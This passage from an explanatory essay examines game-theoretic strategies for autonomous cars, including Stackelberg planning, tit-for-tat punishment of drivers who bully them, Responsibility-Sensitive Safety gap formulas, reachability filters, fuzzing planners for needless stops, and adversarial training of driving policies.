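Here $R_R$ is the car's reward and $R_H$ is the driver's. The researchers estimated $R_H$ by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. In one example on Sadigh and colleagues' poster, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that expects the driver to brake merges in front. The method also led a car to block two lanes so that the driver moved to a third, and to back up slightly at a junction so that the driver went first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. In a driving-simulator study described in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), the car earned a significantly higher reward when it anticipated people's responses than when it treated them as obstacles.

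Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026) point out in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* that a planner which calculates how its own changes alter the other side's response may find a Stackelberg equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. A programmer can therefore make a car the leader without meaning to. In their one-step example, two vehicles start at the same point on a line, with targets one unit away in opposite directions. Both are also penalised for moving fast and for any final gap other than half a unit. At the Nash equilibrium, each moves 0.333 units and has a cost of 0.306. If the first vehicle allows for the other's response, it moves 0.4 units and the other moves 0.3. The first vehicle's cost falls to 0.300 while the other's rises to 0.330, so the follower loses more than four times what the leader gains.

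The human driver may not respond as the planner assumes. In the formula above, the driver knows the car's whole plan and adapts to it. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider this assumption hardly realistic beyond a very short time ahead. They tested planners that rely on it against simulated drivers on a two-lane highway. When a planner that looked 2 seconds ahead met a driver who held a steady 24 m/s, the car had to brake abruptly and stayed behind her, because at every step the planner still predicted that she would accelerate as hard as possible to get out of its way. In a difficult merge, another planner that relied on influencing the driver moved the car into her lane before it had passed her, and the cars collided.

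Fisac and colleagues' own planner assumes less. It solves a simplified game covering the next 5 seconds in half-second steps. At each step the car moves first, and the human driver sees only that move and responds with some error. A second planner then uses the result to choose a detailed path for the next half second. The car drove up close behind a slower driver because the planner predicted that she would change lanes. If she didn't, the car changed lanes and overtook her. The car no longer depends on her giving way, but many drivers would reasonably object to the tailgating.

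A model of the driver that is correct at first may later become wrong. The Stackelberg model assumes that the car acts first and the human responds, although *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) acknowledges that in practice both act at once. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), simulated drivers at first respond to the car, but can later start acting first and expect the car to respond. After a crash they become defensive again. Ordinary Stackelberg planning does not account for such changes. If drivers learn that a car merges in front of them only because it expects them to brake, some may brake less readily.

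### Punishing bullies on a one-lane bridge

A car that cannot threaten someone with a crash may still be able to delay them the next time they meet. The folk theorem, a basic result about repeated games, shows that if players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, the threat of later punishment can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. The harshest punishment may be dangerous, though, and it also harms the player who imposes it.

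Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for a milder one. The car chooses the policy that is best for itself among those that hold the other driver's reward to a limit $\theta$:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\; V_A\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B\big(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)\big) \le \theta.$$

Here, $V_A$ is the car's expected reward, $V_B$ is the human driver's, and $M(\pi_A)$ is the driver's best response to the car's policy $\pi_A$. Without the limit, this is the ordinary Stackelberg problem.

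They tested it in an online game in which a person and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. In each round, one of them started noticeably closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents in each, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross. A participant bullied the car by forcing it to back off the bridge and finishing first when the car had the right of way, or by blocking it until the round ended.

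The 18 people in the control group met a cautious car that followed the right-of-way rules but backed off whenever someone forced it to. The 37 people in the experimental group met a car that behaved the same way until they bullied it. In the next round, it punished them by taking the bridge first and creeping along for about 18 seconds, until the participant could earn no more than $\theta = 2$ cents, and then drove off. If participants behaved fairly, the car cooperated in the following round. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, treats the other player as they acted last time.

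In the simplified game that the researchers used for their calculations, a driver earned about 12 cents by going first and 10 by going second. Bullying therefore gained a driver about 2 cents, while the punishment cost 8 to 10. The ordinary Stackelberg solution would have been a car that always took the bridge first, and the harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge permanently.

About 15% of participants never bullied the car. Cooper and colleagues left them out of the comparison, since they never saw the punishment.

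| Participants who bullied | Control group | Experimental group |
|---|---|---|
| **Only once** | 0 | 14 |
| **More than once** | 16 | 17 |

A difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. One person in the control group wrote, "I just did whatever was in my own best interests". In the experimental group, 17 of the 31 bullies bullied again, but most of the group stopped after a few rounds. Each punished round also took away an opportunity to bully, so a count of all the bullying would overstate the deterrent effect. But the lost opportunities cannot explain why the other 14 stopped after the first time.

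The punishment did not make the car seem much less fair. In the experimental group, 85% described its behaviour as fair, compared with 91% in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups differed far more about their own driving, which 73% of the experimental group and 32% of the control group called fair. Only the 73% corresponds to a whole number of people in groups of 37 and 18, so the survey probably covered a slightly different set of participants.

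The car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout each punishing round. Cooper and colleagues say that without honking, participants did not understand why the car behaved as it did. The experiment therefore tested the punishment and the honking together, though survey comments suggest that the lost money mattered most.

The car's rule is deterministic because the situation it responds to includes whether the other driver bullied the car in the last round. Participants could predict exactly what the car would do, and their best response was to respect the right of way. A fixed rule can therefore resist exploitation if its output depends on how people have behaved.

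### Meeting the same person again

On the bridge, the car that punished a driver was always the one the driver had bullied. In a city, people seldom know when they will next meet the same car. Suppose pushing in gains someone $g$ seconds, a later punishment costs them $\ell$ seconds, and the next car they come into conflict with recognises them with probability $r$. The punishment deters them only if

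$$r\,\ell > g.$$

With the figures from the simplified bridge game, $r$ must exceed about 25%. Bullying in the last of the 20 rounds carried no penalty, because no round followed it.

An operator can raise $r$ by letting its cars share records of past encounters, so that one car can punish a person who cut in on another. Number plates would make this feasible for drivers, but pedestrians are harder to identify without face recognition. European data protection law restricts face recognition, and many people would object to its use to prevent a few seconds' delay. The fleet could instead drive more assertively on streets where people often exploit it, but this would also punish people who had done nothing wrong.

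Punishing on a public road is also difficult. A car that dawdles on a bridge holds up everyone behind it and may break the law. In a punishing round, Cooper's car went first even when the participant had the right of way, which a manufacturer could not easily defend. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If two fleets use it and one wrongly concludes that the other has pushed in, it punishes the other fleet, which sees this as bullying and retaliates. Occasionally letting an offence pass can break the cycle, but it weakens the deterrent.

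### What different equilibrium concepts assume

Game theorists predict behaviour using several kinds of equilibrium, which differ in what the players know when they choose and in how reliably the players choose well. Once the car's policy is fixed and people know it, Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium both predict that people play a best response.

| Concept | What it assumes | What it predicts in Chicken |
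|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Each side best-responds to the other's actual strategy | People go if the car always yields and wait if it always goes |
| **Stackelberg** | The follower knows the leader's strategy | The same, and a car that can commit chooses to go |
| **Correlated** | A signal advises each side, and neither gains by disobeying advice it has seen | People follow the signal if the car really goes when the signal tells it to |
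| **Coarse correlated** | Neither side gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal | The same as correlated, because each side has only two actions |
| **Quantal response** | People choose better actions more often, but make mistakes | People usually go if the car always yields, but some wait |

A traffic light is the standard example of a signal that produces a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose the light lets the car go half the time and the pedestrian the other half. The side with a red light knows that the other is going, so it loses 2 seconds by waiting and would lose 100 by going. The side with a green light gains nothing by yielding. Each loses 1 second on average and nobody crashes. The city can choose how to divide the delay. If the car has priority 70% of the time, it loses 0.6 seconds on average and the pedestrian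 loses 1.4, and both still do best by obeying.

A car that brakes for anyone in the road undermines this equilibrium. A pedestrian at a red light who knows that the car will stop loses nothing by stepping out and 2 seconds by waiting. Pedestrians then need another reason to obey the light, such as a fine, respect for the law or some doubt about the car's brakes.

Coarse correlated equilibrium requires less of the players. They have to decide whether to follow the signal before they see it, and each must do at least as well by following it as by switching to any single strategy. In symbols, joint behaviour $\pi$ is an approximate equilibrium of this kind if

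$$\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \le \epsilon$$

for every player $i$, and an exact one if $\epsilon = 0$. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a signal could tell both players to make the same randomly chosen move. They would always tie, and a player who ignored the signal and always played rock would do no better on average. But a player who saw the advice "rock" would know that the opponent had it too, and could win with paper. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium and not a correlated one.

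In *TrafficGamer*, Qiao, Quan and colleagues (2024) generate dangerous traffic scenes. They first train a model to imitate recorded drivers, then use reinforcement learning to adjust all the vehicles together towards a coarse correlated equilibrium, with rewards for progress and penalties for faults such as collisions. A tester can make the traffic more or less competitive by changing the minimum distance between vehicles and how strongly drivers avoid risk.

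Qiao and colleagues chose coarse correlated equilibrium for practical reasons. Nash equilibria are hard to compute and assume that drivers know far more about each other than they do, while a correlated equilibrium needs a precise public signal. They argue that coarse correlated equilibrium needs only rough signals, such as a warning of an obstacle ahead. However, the formal definition restricts only when a player may depart from the signal, not how precise the signal must be. This restriction is a weakness for testing a fixed driving policy, because drivers on a real road can change their minds after seeing what others are about to do. The simulated vehicles also adapt to one another rather than to one particular policy, so their resulting behavior may not include the best response to the car under test.

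Quantal response drops the assumption that people always choose the best action. If action $b$ has expected payoff $u(b)$, a person chooses it with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\lambda u(b')}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows, people's choices come closer to a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses in this way and allows for the others' mistakes. Fisac and colleagues used the formula to model their simulated driver's choices in the 5-second game. Their car overtook when $\lambda$ was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3 because the driver seemed too unpredictable. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (2024) applies the same model to a person who shares control of a single car with a planner.

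Small threats work much less well against people who make mistakes. In the Chicken table with $\lambda = 1$, a pedestrian goes 73% of the time if the car always yields, and the car loses 1.73 seconds on average. If the car goes once in 99 encounters, the pedestrian's two choices have the same expected payoff, so the pedestrian goes half the time. The car then loses 1.99 seconds on average, more than if it always yielded, and hits somebody in 1 of every 198 encounters. It has to go five times as often to bring its loss down to 1.06 seconds, and it still crashes in about 1 of every 1,100 encounters. The formula may be too optimistic, because it makes serious mistakes rare, while a person who hasn't seen the car is no more careful when the crash would be worse.

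### When two cars choose different equilibria

If two manufacturers program their cars for different equilibria of Chicken, both cars may go or both may wait, even though each car's action would be the best response if the other car followed the same equilibrium.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested this with one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. Each controller compared possible accelerations over the next 1.5 seconds and penalized driving at the wrong speed, accelerating hard and coming close to the other car. One version searched for a Nash equilibrium and the other for a Stackelberg equilibrium, which required specifying in advance whether the controller's car was the leader or the follower.

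| Controllers | Result |
|---|---|
| **Nash, equal distances** | Both stop and stay stopped |
| **Nash, one car 20 cm closer** | The difference settles who passes first |
| **One leader, one follower** | The leader goes and the follower yields |
| **Two leaders** | The cars collide |
| **Two followers** | Both yield |

Kataria and colleagues' simulation had not predicted the collision. They report that one of the two simulated leaders yielded, and attribute the different outcome with the real cars to errors in measuring position and speed. But the centres of the simulated cars came within 2.3 cm of each other, far less than the width of a car at this scale, so the cars presumably overlapped and the simulation was probably not safe either.

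The controllers also differed in how they recovered when the other car behaved unexpectedly. In one test, the other car approached fast and then braked. The leader controller went ahead, but the Nash and follower controllers, which had stopped for the other car, stayed stopped after it slowed. A controller that yields safely may therefore still need a rule for when to start again.

The deadlock between equal cars shows a limit of determinism. If two cars run the same deterministic policy and see exactly mirrored situations, they must make the same choice, and more calculation cannot let one go first. Something must distinguish them, whether a difference in arrival time, a traffic rule, a message between the cars or an outside authority. *Who Plays First?* (2024) studies the last of these for groups of robots, where a regulator such as an air traffic controller picks the order of play that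 is best for everyone.

Giving way to traffic from the right settles most meetings of two cars at a junction, but if four cars arrive at once from four directions, each has to wait for the one on its right. A small amount of randomness can break such a tie without threatening anyone. If two stopped cars each independently creep forward with probability one half every second, exactly one of them moves in half of those seconds, so the tie lasts two seconds on average. If both creep forward, they can stop and try again.

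## Fixed rules built for the worst case

A car can also protect itself with a deterministic rule that works against every opponent who stays within stated limits, such as a maximum rate of braking. Engineers work out the worst that other road users could do within those limits and program the car to be ready for it. The car doesn't have to predict what others will do, hide its plans or threaten anyone. An opponent who has read the rule still can't make the car cause a crash, but may find easy ways to delay it.

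### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others into formulas. The researchers wanted a proof of safety because road tests would take too long. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would require about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would restart the count.

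The simplest formula covers one car following another in a single lane. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the limits allow, while the rear car speeds up until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if it is at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a$ during that time and then brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

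Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it reacts, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m, or about two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

If the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead respects the braking limit and doesn't reverse. The proof goes from one safe moment to the next, showing that when the gap becomes unsafe, there is still enough room for the response to prevent a crash until the gap is safe again. In heavier traffic,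 the car repeats the calculation for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest result.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the RSS rules for speed and following distance with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It also translated the model into Python code to which the safety proof still applies. The proof covers the logic of the rules but not sensor errors, such as a radar missing the car ahead.

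### Not causing a crash and not being hit

RSS guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, but other road users can still crash into it. A car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway, for example, cannot stop one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. However, they prove that no collisions would happen if every road user followed RSS.

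Some crashes have no clear culprit under RSS. If a car on a motorway swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the car behind it may be unable to stop. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and many drivers keep less distance. RSS allows the follower to assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that driver isn't, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle without having broken any rule.

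Under RSS, a car's duty to a pedestrian depends on who has priority. If a person is waiting at a red light, an approaching car with a green light can drive past at normal speed. If the person steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car has to brake despite its priority. If the person steps out later and the car hits them, the car is not responsible. However, another RSS rule requires the car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing a different one.

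### Reachability filters

The single-lane formula can be worked out by hand, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a similar boundary numerically for cars that can also steer. It treats an encounter as a zero-sum game in which the other driver tries to hit the car and the car tries to escape. For every state $z$, meaning the positions, directions and speeds of both vehicles, it calculates $V(z)$, the smallest distance that will ever separate the vehicles if both sides play optimally. A negative value means they overlap. The states with $V(z) \le 0$, from which the other driver can force a collision, form the avoid set. The car needs no randomness to stay out of it, because each driver controls only their own vehicle and the game satisfies Isaacs' condition.

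Forward reachability instead keeps the car away from every place the other vehicle could reach within a certain time. This area soon covers the whole road because the method does not account for the car's ability to react later. The avoid set is smaller because its calculation assumes the car can respond to each of the other vehicle's moves.

Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, used the avoid set as a filter between a car's planner and its controls. While $V(z)$ is above a small buffer $\epsilon$, the car follows the planner. Once it falls to $\epsilon$ or below, the car may use only controls $a$ for which

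$$\min_b \nabla V(z)\cdot f(z,a,b) \ge 0,$$

where $f$ gives the motion of the two vehicles and $b$ is the other driver's control. The left-hand side is the rate at which $V$ changes if the other driver does the worst thing possible, so the condition stops $V$ from falling further. Among the controls that meet it, the car picks one that keeps it close to its plan. Earlier systems switched to the strongest possible evasive action instead.

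Leung and colleagues tested the filter on a full-size experimental car, which had to swap lanes at about 8 m/s with a vehicle beside it within a limited distance. The other vehicle was usually virtual and steered by a person with a joystick, sometimes straight at the real car. The filter protected the car almost as well as switching to full evasion, and the forces on the car were almost as low as without any protection. The team also reported some successful runs at 4 m/s with a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, which the real car had to track with its own sensors.

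The model's guarantee did not fully hold on the road. $V$ dropped below zero in every case, even with full evasion, and in one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 m in a few tenths of a second, which means a perfect attacker could then have forced the cars to overlap by 30 cm. Leung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's assumption that the car could change its steering angle instantly, when turning the wheels from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds.

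A more accurate model would take much longer to compute. Their model describes the encounter with seven numbers, and calculating $V$ for roughly 10 million combinations of them took about 70 hours. The car then only had to look up the results, which it did 100 times a second. An eighth number with nine possible values would multiply the computing time by about nine, to nearly four weeks. Adding a third vehicle would require several more numbers.

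### The price of wider limits

Wider limits on other people's behaviour make the guarantee hold in more situations, but they make the car more cautious. The table shows how the minimum gap in the RSS example grows with the assumed braking of the car in front. The last column shows how many cars could pass per hour if all were 5 m long and kept exactly this gap.

| Hardest braking assumed | Minimum gap at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
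|---|---|---|
| **6 m/s²** | 32 m | 1,940 |
| **8 m/s²** | 40 m | 1,590 |
| **10 m/s²** | 45 m | 1,430 |
| **No limit** | 65 m | 1,020 |

If the car assumes no limit on how hard other vehicles can brake, it treats every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

Pedestrians are a harder case because they stand so close to the road. A car that had to allow for a person at the kerb jumping in front of it at any instant would have to be able to stop within one metre when it was one metre away. With the settings in the example, its speed at that point could be no more than 0.7 m/s (under 3 km/h), so it would have to crawl past every bus stop.

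Leung and colleagues faced the same trade-off in choosing their buffer. A buffer above 0.5 m might have given the steering time to catch up. But $V$ was already about 0.5 m when the two cars started side by side, so a larger buffer would have made the filter intervene from the start and prevented the lane swap even with a cooperative driver.

### Safe from crashes but easy to delay

The value $V$ measures only how close the vehicles come to each other, so a policy can have a perfect guarantee against crashes and still lose a lot of time. A parked car with its brakes on is an extreme example. If an opponent wants to delay the car, its best response is to trigger the car's protective reaction with as little effort as possible.

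On a motorway, the RSS car's 40 m gap leaves room for other drivers to cut in. Suppose a driver at the same speed pulls in 20 m ahead of the car. Under RSS, this driver has cut in too closely, but the car must still restore the safe gap if it can. It falls back by 20 m, which delays it by one second, and the other driver loses nothing. If this happens once a minute, the car takes less than 2% longer to arrive, so in flowing traffic the loss is small even if many drivers exploit the rule.

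A pedestrian can delay the car more. With the same settings, RSS requires a car travelling at 30 km/h to brake for anyone who steps out more than about 15 m ahead. Stopping and getting back up to speed adds about three seconds to the trip, on top of the time the car spends waiting.

The reachability filter can react even to lawful driving. In a simulation by Leung and colleagues, the other car stayed in its own lane but slightly towards the robot car's side. With a buffer of only 0.05 m, the filter made the robot car swerve out of its lane, and if the software did not represent the edge of the road, the car left the road altogether. Limiting how far its planned path could stray sideways made it steer smoothly back. The other driver would have given up nothing and might not have noticed. The robot car swerved partly because the model allowed the other car to change direction more abruptly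 than a real car can, so a more realistic model would make the robot car safer and harder to exploit.

### Planners that stop without need

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) treats unnecessary stopping as a security problem. It defines an attack as making a planner give up a normal driving decision so that the car fails to complete its trip or completes it much later. The attacker may use only ordinary objects and road users that seem harmless and obey traffic rules. Putting an obstacle directly in the car's path doesn't count, because the car should stop for it.

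To tell a needless stop from a sensible one, the researchers wrote down conditions under which a car following normal driving customs would have no need to change its plan. Their software, PlanFuzz, then varied simulated scenes within these conditions and searched for cases where the planner changed its plan anyway. They tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, using nearly 12,000 starting scenes from eight kinds of driving situation. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. The researchers checked the results by hand and found no false alarms.

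These planners followed rules written by programmers, and the flaws are in particular versions of the software from several years ago, so they do not show how often a current robotaxi would stop unnecessarily. But the incentive behind such flaws probably persists. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies make planners as cautious as possible because a single fatal crash can do enormous damage to a business. They add that needless stops can badly hurt a robotaxi service's reputation and revenue.

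Needless stops also happen without an attacker. A passenger's video showed a Waymo car stuck at roadworks for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called remote operators twice, which made the situation worse, and a crew eventually had to come out. Wan and colleagues suspected the planner was at fault, because the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, but they could not confirm this.

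Developers can run a search like PlanFuzz, whose code is published, before each release. A planner could also reduce the effect of a needless stop by making the car creep forward afterwards. At 1 m/s, the RSS car in the example needs only 1.25 m to stop for a stationary object, so it can creep past a doubtful one without giving up its guarantee. Creeping forward doesn't help against people who deliberately stand in front of a robotaxi.

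### Choosing the limits

RSS doesn't include values for how hard the car in front might brake or how quickly a pedestrian might start to run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what every driver is entitled to assume about the others.

The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of driving situations, it lists the minimum assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model has to take into account. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), slides on the draft, illustrates the idea with the question of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump out at any moment.

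The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the web page of the IEEE group that wrote it. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard neither prescribes how the automated car should behave nor gives a procedure for testing whether a car conforms. UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, gives exact numbers for the cut-ins that a lane-keeping system must handle.

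A later guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes how developers can choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation unfolds and check the results. The values can come from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used such data to derive limits for four situations and tied them to a measurable rate of occurrence. A developer can then say how often ordinary drivers exceed a limit, which is more informative than calling it reasonable.

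Two cars can each follow reasonable assumptions and still be unsafe together. In the example, a car whose manufacturer assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² follows at 32 m. If the car ahead comes from another manufacturer and is designed to brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 40 m. RSS avoids this mismatch by applying each limit in both directions, so a car that relies on others not to brake harder than $b_{\max}$ must not brake harder than that itself. IEEE 2846 does not guarantee that conforming cars are safe with each other. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* proposes a theory of which cars a test should admit so that any combination of them is safe, even though each car is tested separately.

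### Exceeding the limits on purpose

A limit on driver behavior estimated from recorded traffic is based on people who mostly weren't trying to exceed it. If 1 driver in 10,000 brakes harder than the limit, a car that relies on it will rarely encounter such braking in ordinary traffic. But someone who knows the limit and wants to cause a crash can exceed it every time.

A small excess may do no harm, because RSS also makes pessimistic assumptions about the car itself. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops 5 m sooner, and a follower that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 23 km/h. The proof no longer applies, but the follower avoids the crash if it brakes at 4.4 m/s² or more, which an ordinary car on a dry road can easily do.

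An attacker can also cut in a few metres ahead and brake at once, leaving the car no way to avoid a collision. The RSS guarantee still holds, since the attacker caused the crash, but it doesn't protect the passengers. It might help the car's owner against someone who stages collisions for insurance money, because the car's recordings could show that the other driver broke the limits.

Reachability has a similar weakness. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same top speed and long-term limits on power, steering and grip, so that a car with enough of a head start could never be caught. Against a faster or more agile vehicle, the avoid set may keep growing as the time horizon lengthens, and the guarantee then holds only for a limited time. The team accepts that absolute safety may be unattainable on a crowded road. Where a collision may be unavoidable, they suggest calculating how severe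 it would be, so that the car would choose a slow or glancing impact over a fast, direct one.

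## Training a driving policy against an adversary

The worst-case rules above depend on limits that someone has to specify in advance. In adversarial training, software searches for a driving policy's weaknesses while the policy is still learning. The policy practises among disturbances or road users controlled by a second policy, and the two improve together. The result is usually a neural network that nobody can check by hand, so engineers have to judge its robustness by testing.

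### Alternating updates

Pinto and colleagues set out the standard method in 2017 under the name robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers in the driver's network and $\psi$ those in the adversary's. The aim is to solve

$$\max_\theta \min_\psi\; J(\theta,\psi), \qquad J(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the driver's and the adversary's actions in state $s_t$, $r$ is the driver's reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The software freezes the adversary and updates the driver a few times to raise $J$. It then freezes the driver, updates the adversary a few times to lower $J$, and starts again. Each half of the cycle is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because a frozen opponent is part of the environment.

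*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) used this method to train a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary disturbed the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum, to represent errors in the vehicle model. Training ran for 4,000 rounds, each with five updates to the driving policy and five to the adversary.

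The solution to the formula is the driver with the best worst-case performance. But each update improves the driver only against its current adversary, and the driver can forget how to handle earlier ones.

### Why training can go in circles

If braking is not an option and a blocked attempt scores 0, the overtaking game becomes matching pennies. Suppose the car starts by always going left. The adversary learns to drift left, so the car learns to go right. The adversary then learns to drift right, the car switches back to left, and the cycle repeats. Whenever training stops, the car has a fixed side that a new opponent can block every time.

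Smaller updates don't remove the problem. Let $x$ run from −1 (the car always goes right) to +1 (always left), and let $y$ describe the other driver in the same way. The car's average score is $(1-xy)/2$. If each side in turn takes a small step in its best direction, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x-\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y+\eta x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The pair $(x,y)$ circles around the equilibrium at (0, 0) without getting closer to it. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $x=0.5$, $y=0$, one circuit takes about 63 rounds, and the car's probability of going left swings between about 25% and 75%. If training ends at 75%, an opponent who always drifts left holds the car to a score of 0.25. Averaged over a whole circuit, the car goes left half the time, which guarantees 0.5.

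Fictitious play deliberately uses this average by having each side learn a best response to everything the other has done so far, instead of only to its latest policy. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the averages converge to an equilibrium even if the latest policies never settle. Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which one neural network learns the best response and a second learns the average policy by imitating the player's own past behaviour.

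Engineers have to average the policies' behaviour, because averaging two networks' weights may produce a driver that passes on neither side. They can pick one saved policy at random for each encounter, or train a network to reproduce the mixture's probabilities.

Developers often deploy only the last network, and often have it take its most probable action every time. This can remove the protection that averaging provided. If the average policy goes left 51% of the time, its deterministic version always goes left, and the guarantee in this game falls from 0.49 to 0. Where road users can see and respond to each other's movements, a deterministic policy may be just as good as a randomized one, but alternating updates don't necessarily converge to it.

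### Double oracle and response oracles

Another way to stop the driver forgetting is to keep the old policies and calculate how to combine them. McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed the double oracle method for this in 2003. It starts with a small game in which each side has only one or a few strategies, and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game, which gives each side a mixed strategy.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's mixed strategy, searching among all strategies in the full game.
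3. Add these responses to the small game. If neither improves on the current solution, stop.

The overtaking game, where braking is worth 0.3 and a blocked attempt is worth 0, takes two rounds. At the start, the car's only strategy is "left" and the other driver's only strategy is "drift left".

| | Solution of the small game | Car's best response | Other driver's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
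| **Start** | Left against drift left, car scores 0 | Right, scoring 1 | Drift left, already included |
| **After round 1** | Right against drift left, car scores 1 | Right, already included | Drift right, car scores 0 |
| **After round 2** | Both sides choose evenly, car scores 0.5 | Nothing above 0.5 | Nothing below 0.5 |

The search ends with the solution of the full game, although braking was never added to the small one. The best responses also give lower and upper limits on the value of the full game, and the gap between them measures how far the search is from the solution. The limits are 0 and 1 after round 1, and both are 0.5 after round 2.

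Real driving has far too many possible policies to search exhaustively. Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, train each new response by reinforcement learning and estimate the scores in the small game by simulation. With ten policies on each side, there are 100 pairings to simulate, and adding one policy to each side creates 21 more. If the method always trained against only the newest opponent, it would become alternating best responses and could cycle again.

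The stopping test can end training too early, because reinforcement learning can miss a better response. The result is a mixture of whole policies, so a manufacturer that ships only the most heavily weighted one loses the guarantee. The guarantee covers zero-sum games. In Chicken, which is not zero-sum, the small game can have several equilibria, and the method does not determine which one other road users will follow.

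### How much a larger set of opponents helps

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested whether training against varied opponents makes a policy harder to exploit. Earlier adversarial training had protected policies against one particular adversary but left them open to new ones. Czempin and Gleave suspected that those policies had met too few kinds of opponent, so they trained each policy against a population of opponents. They then froze the policy and trained a new adversary against it to measure how exploitable it was.

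The new adversaries needed more training to beat policies that had faced a population of opponents, and larger populations tended to give more protection. This made attacks harder, but not necessarily impossible. The experiments used two simple simulated games, and neither involved driving. Doubling the training that an attack needs might deter someone who can experiment only on the road, but it would matter much less to someone who has a copy of the policy and a fast simulator.

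Research on Go-playing programs also gives reason to doubt the robustness of stronger systems. Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that several defences, including repeated adversarial training, stopped known attacks on Go programs, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Go is zero-sum and has far more possible positions than a simple lane change, so the result does not carry over directly to driving. But it shows that testing a defence only against old adversaries can overstate its robustness.

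### Why a fully hostile adversary teaches over-caution

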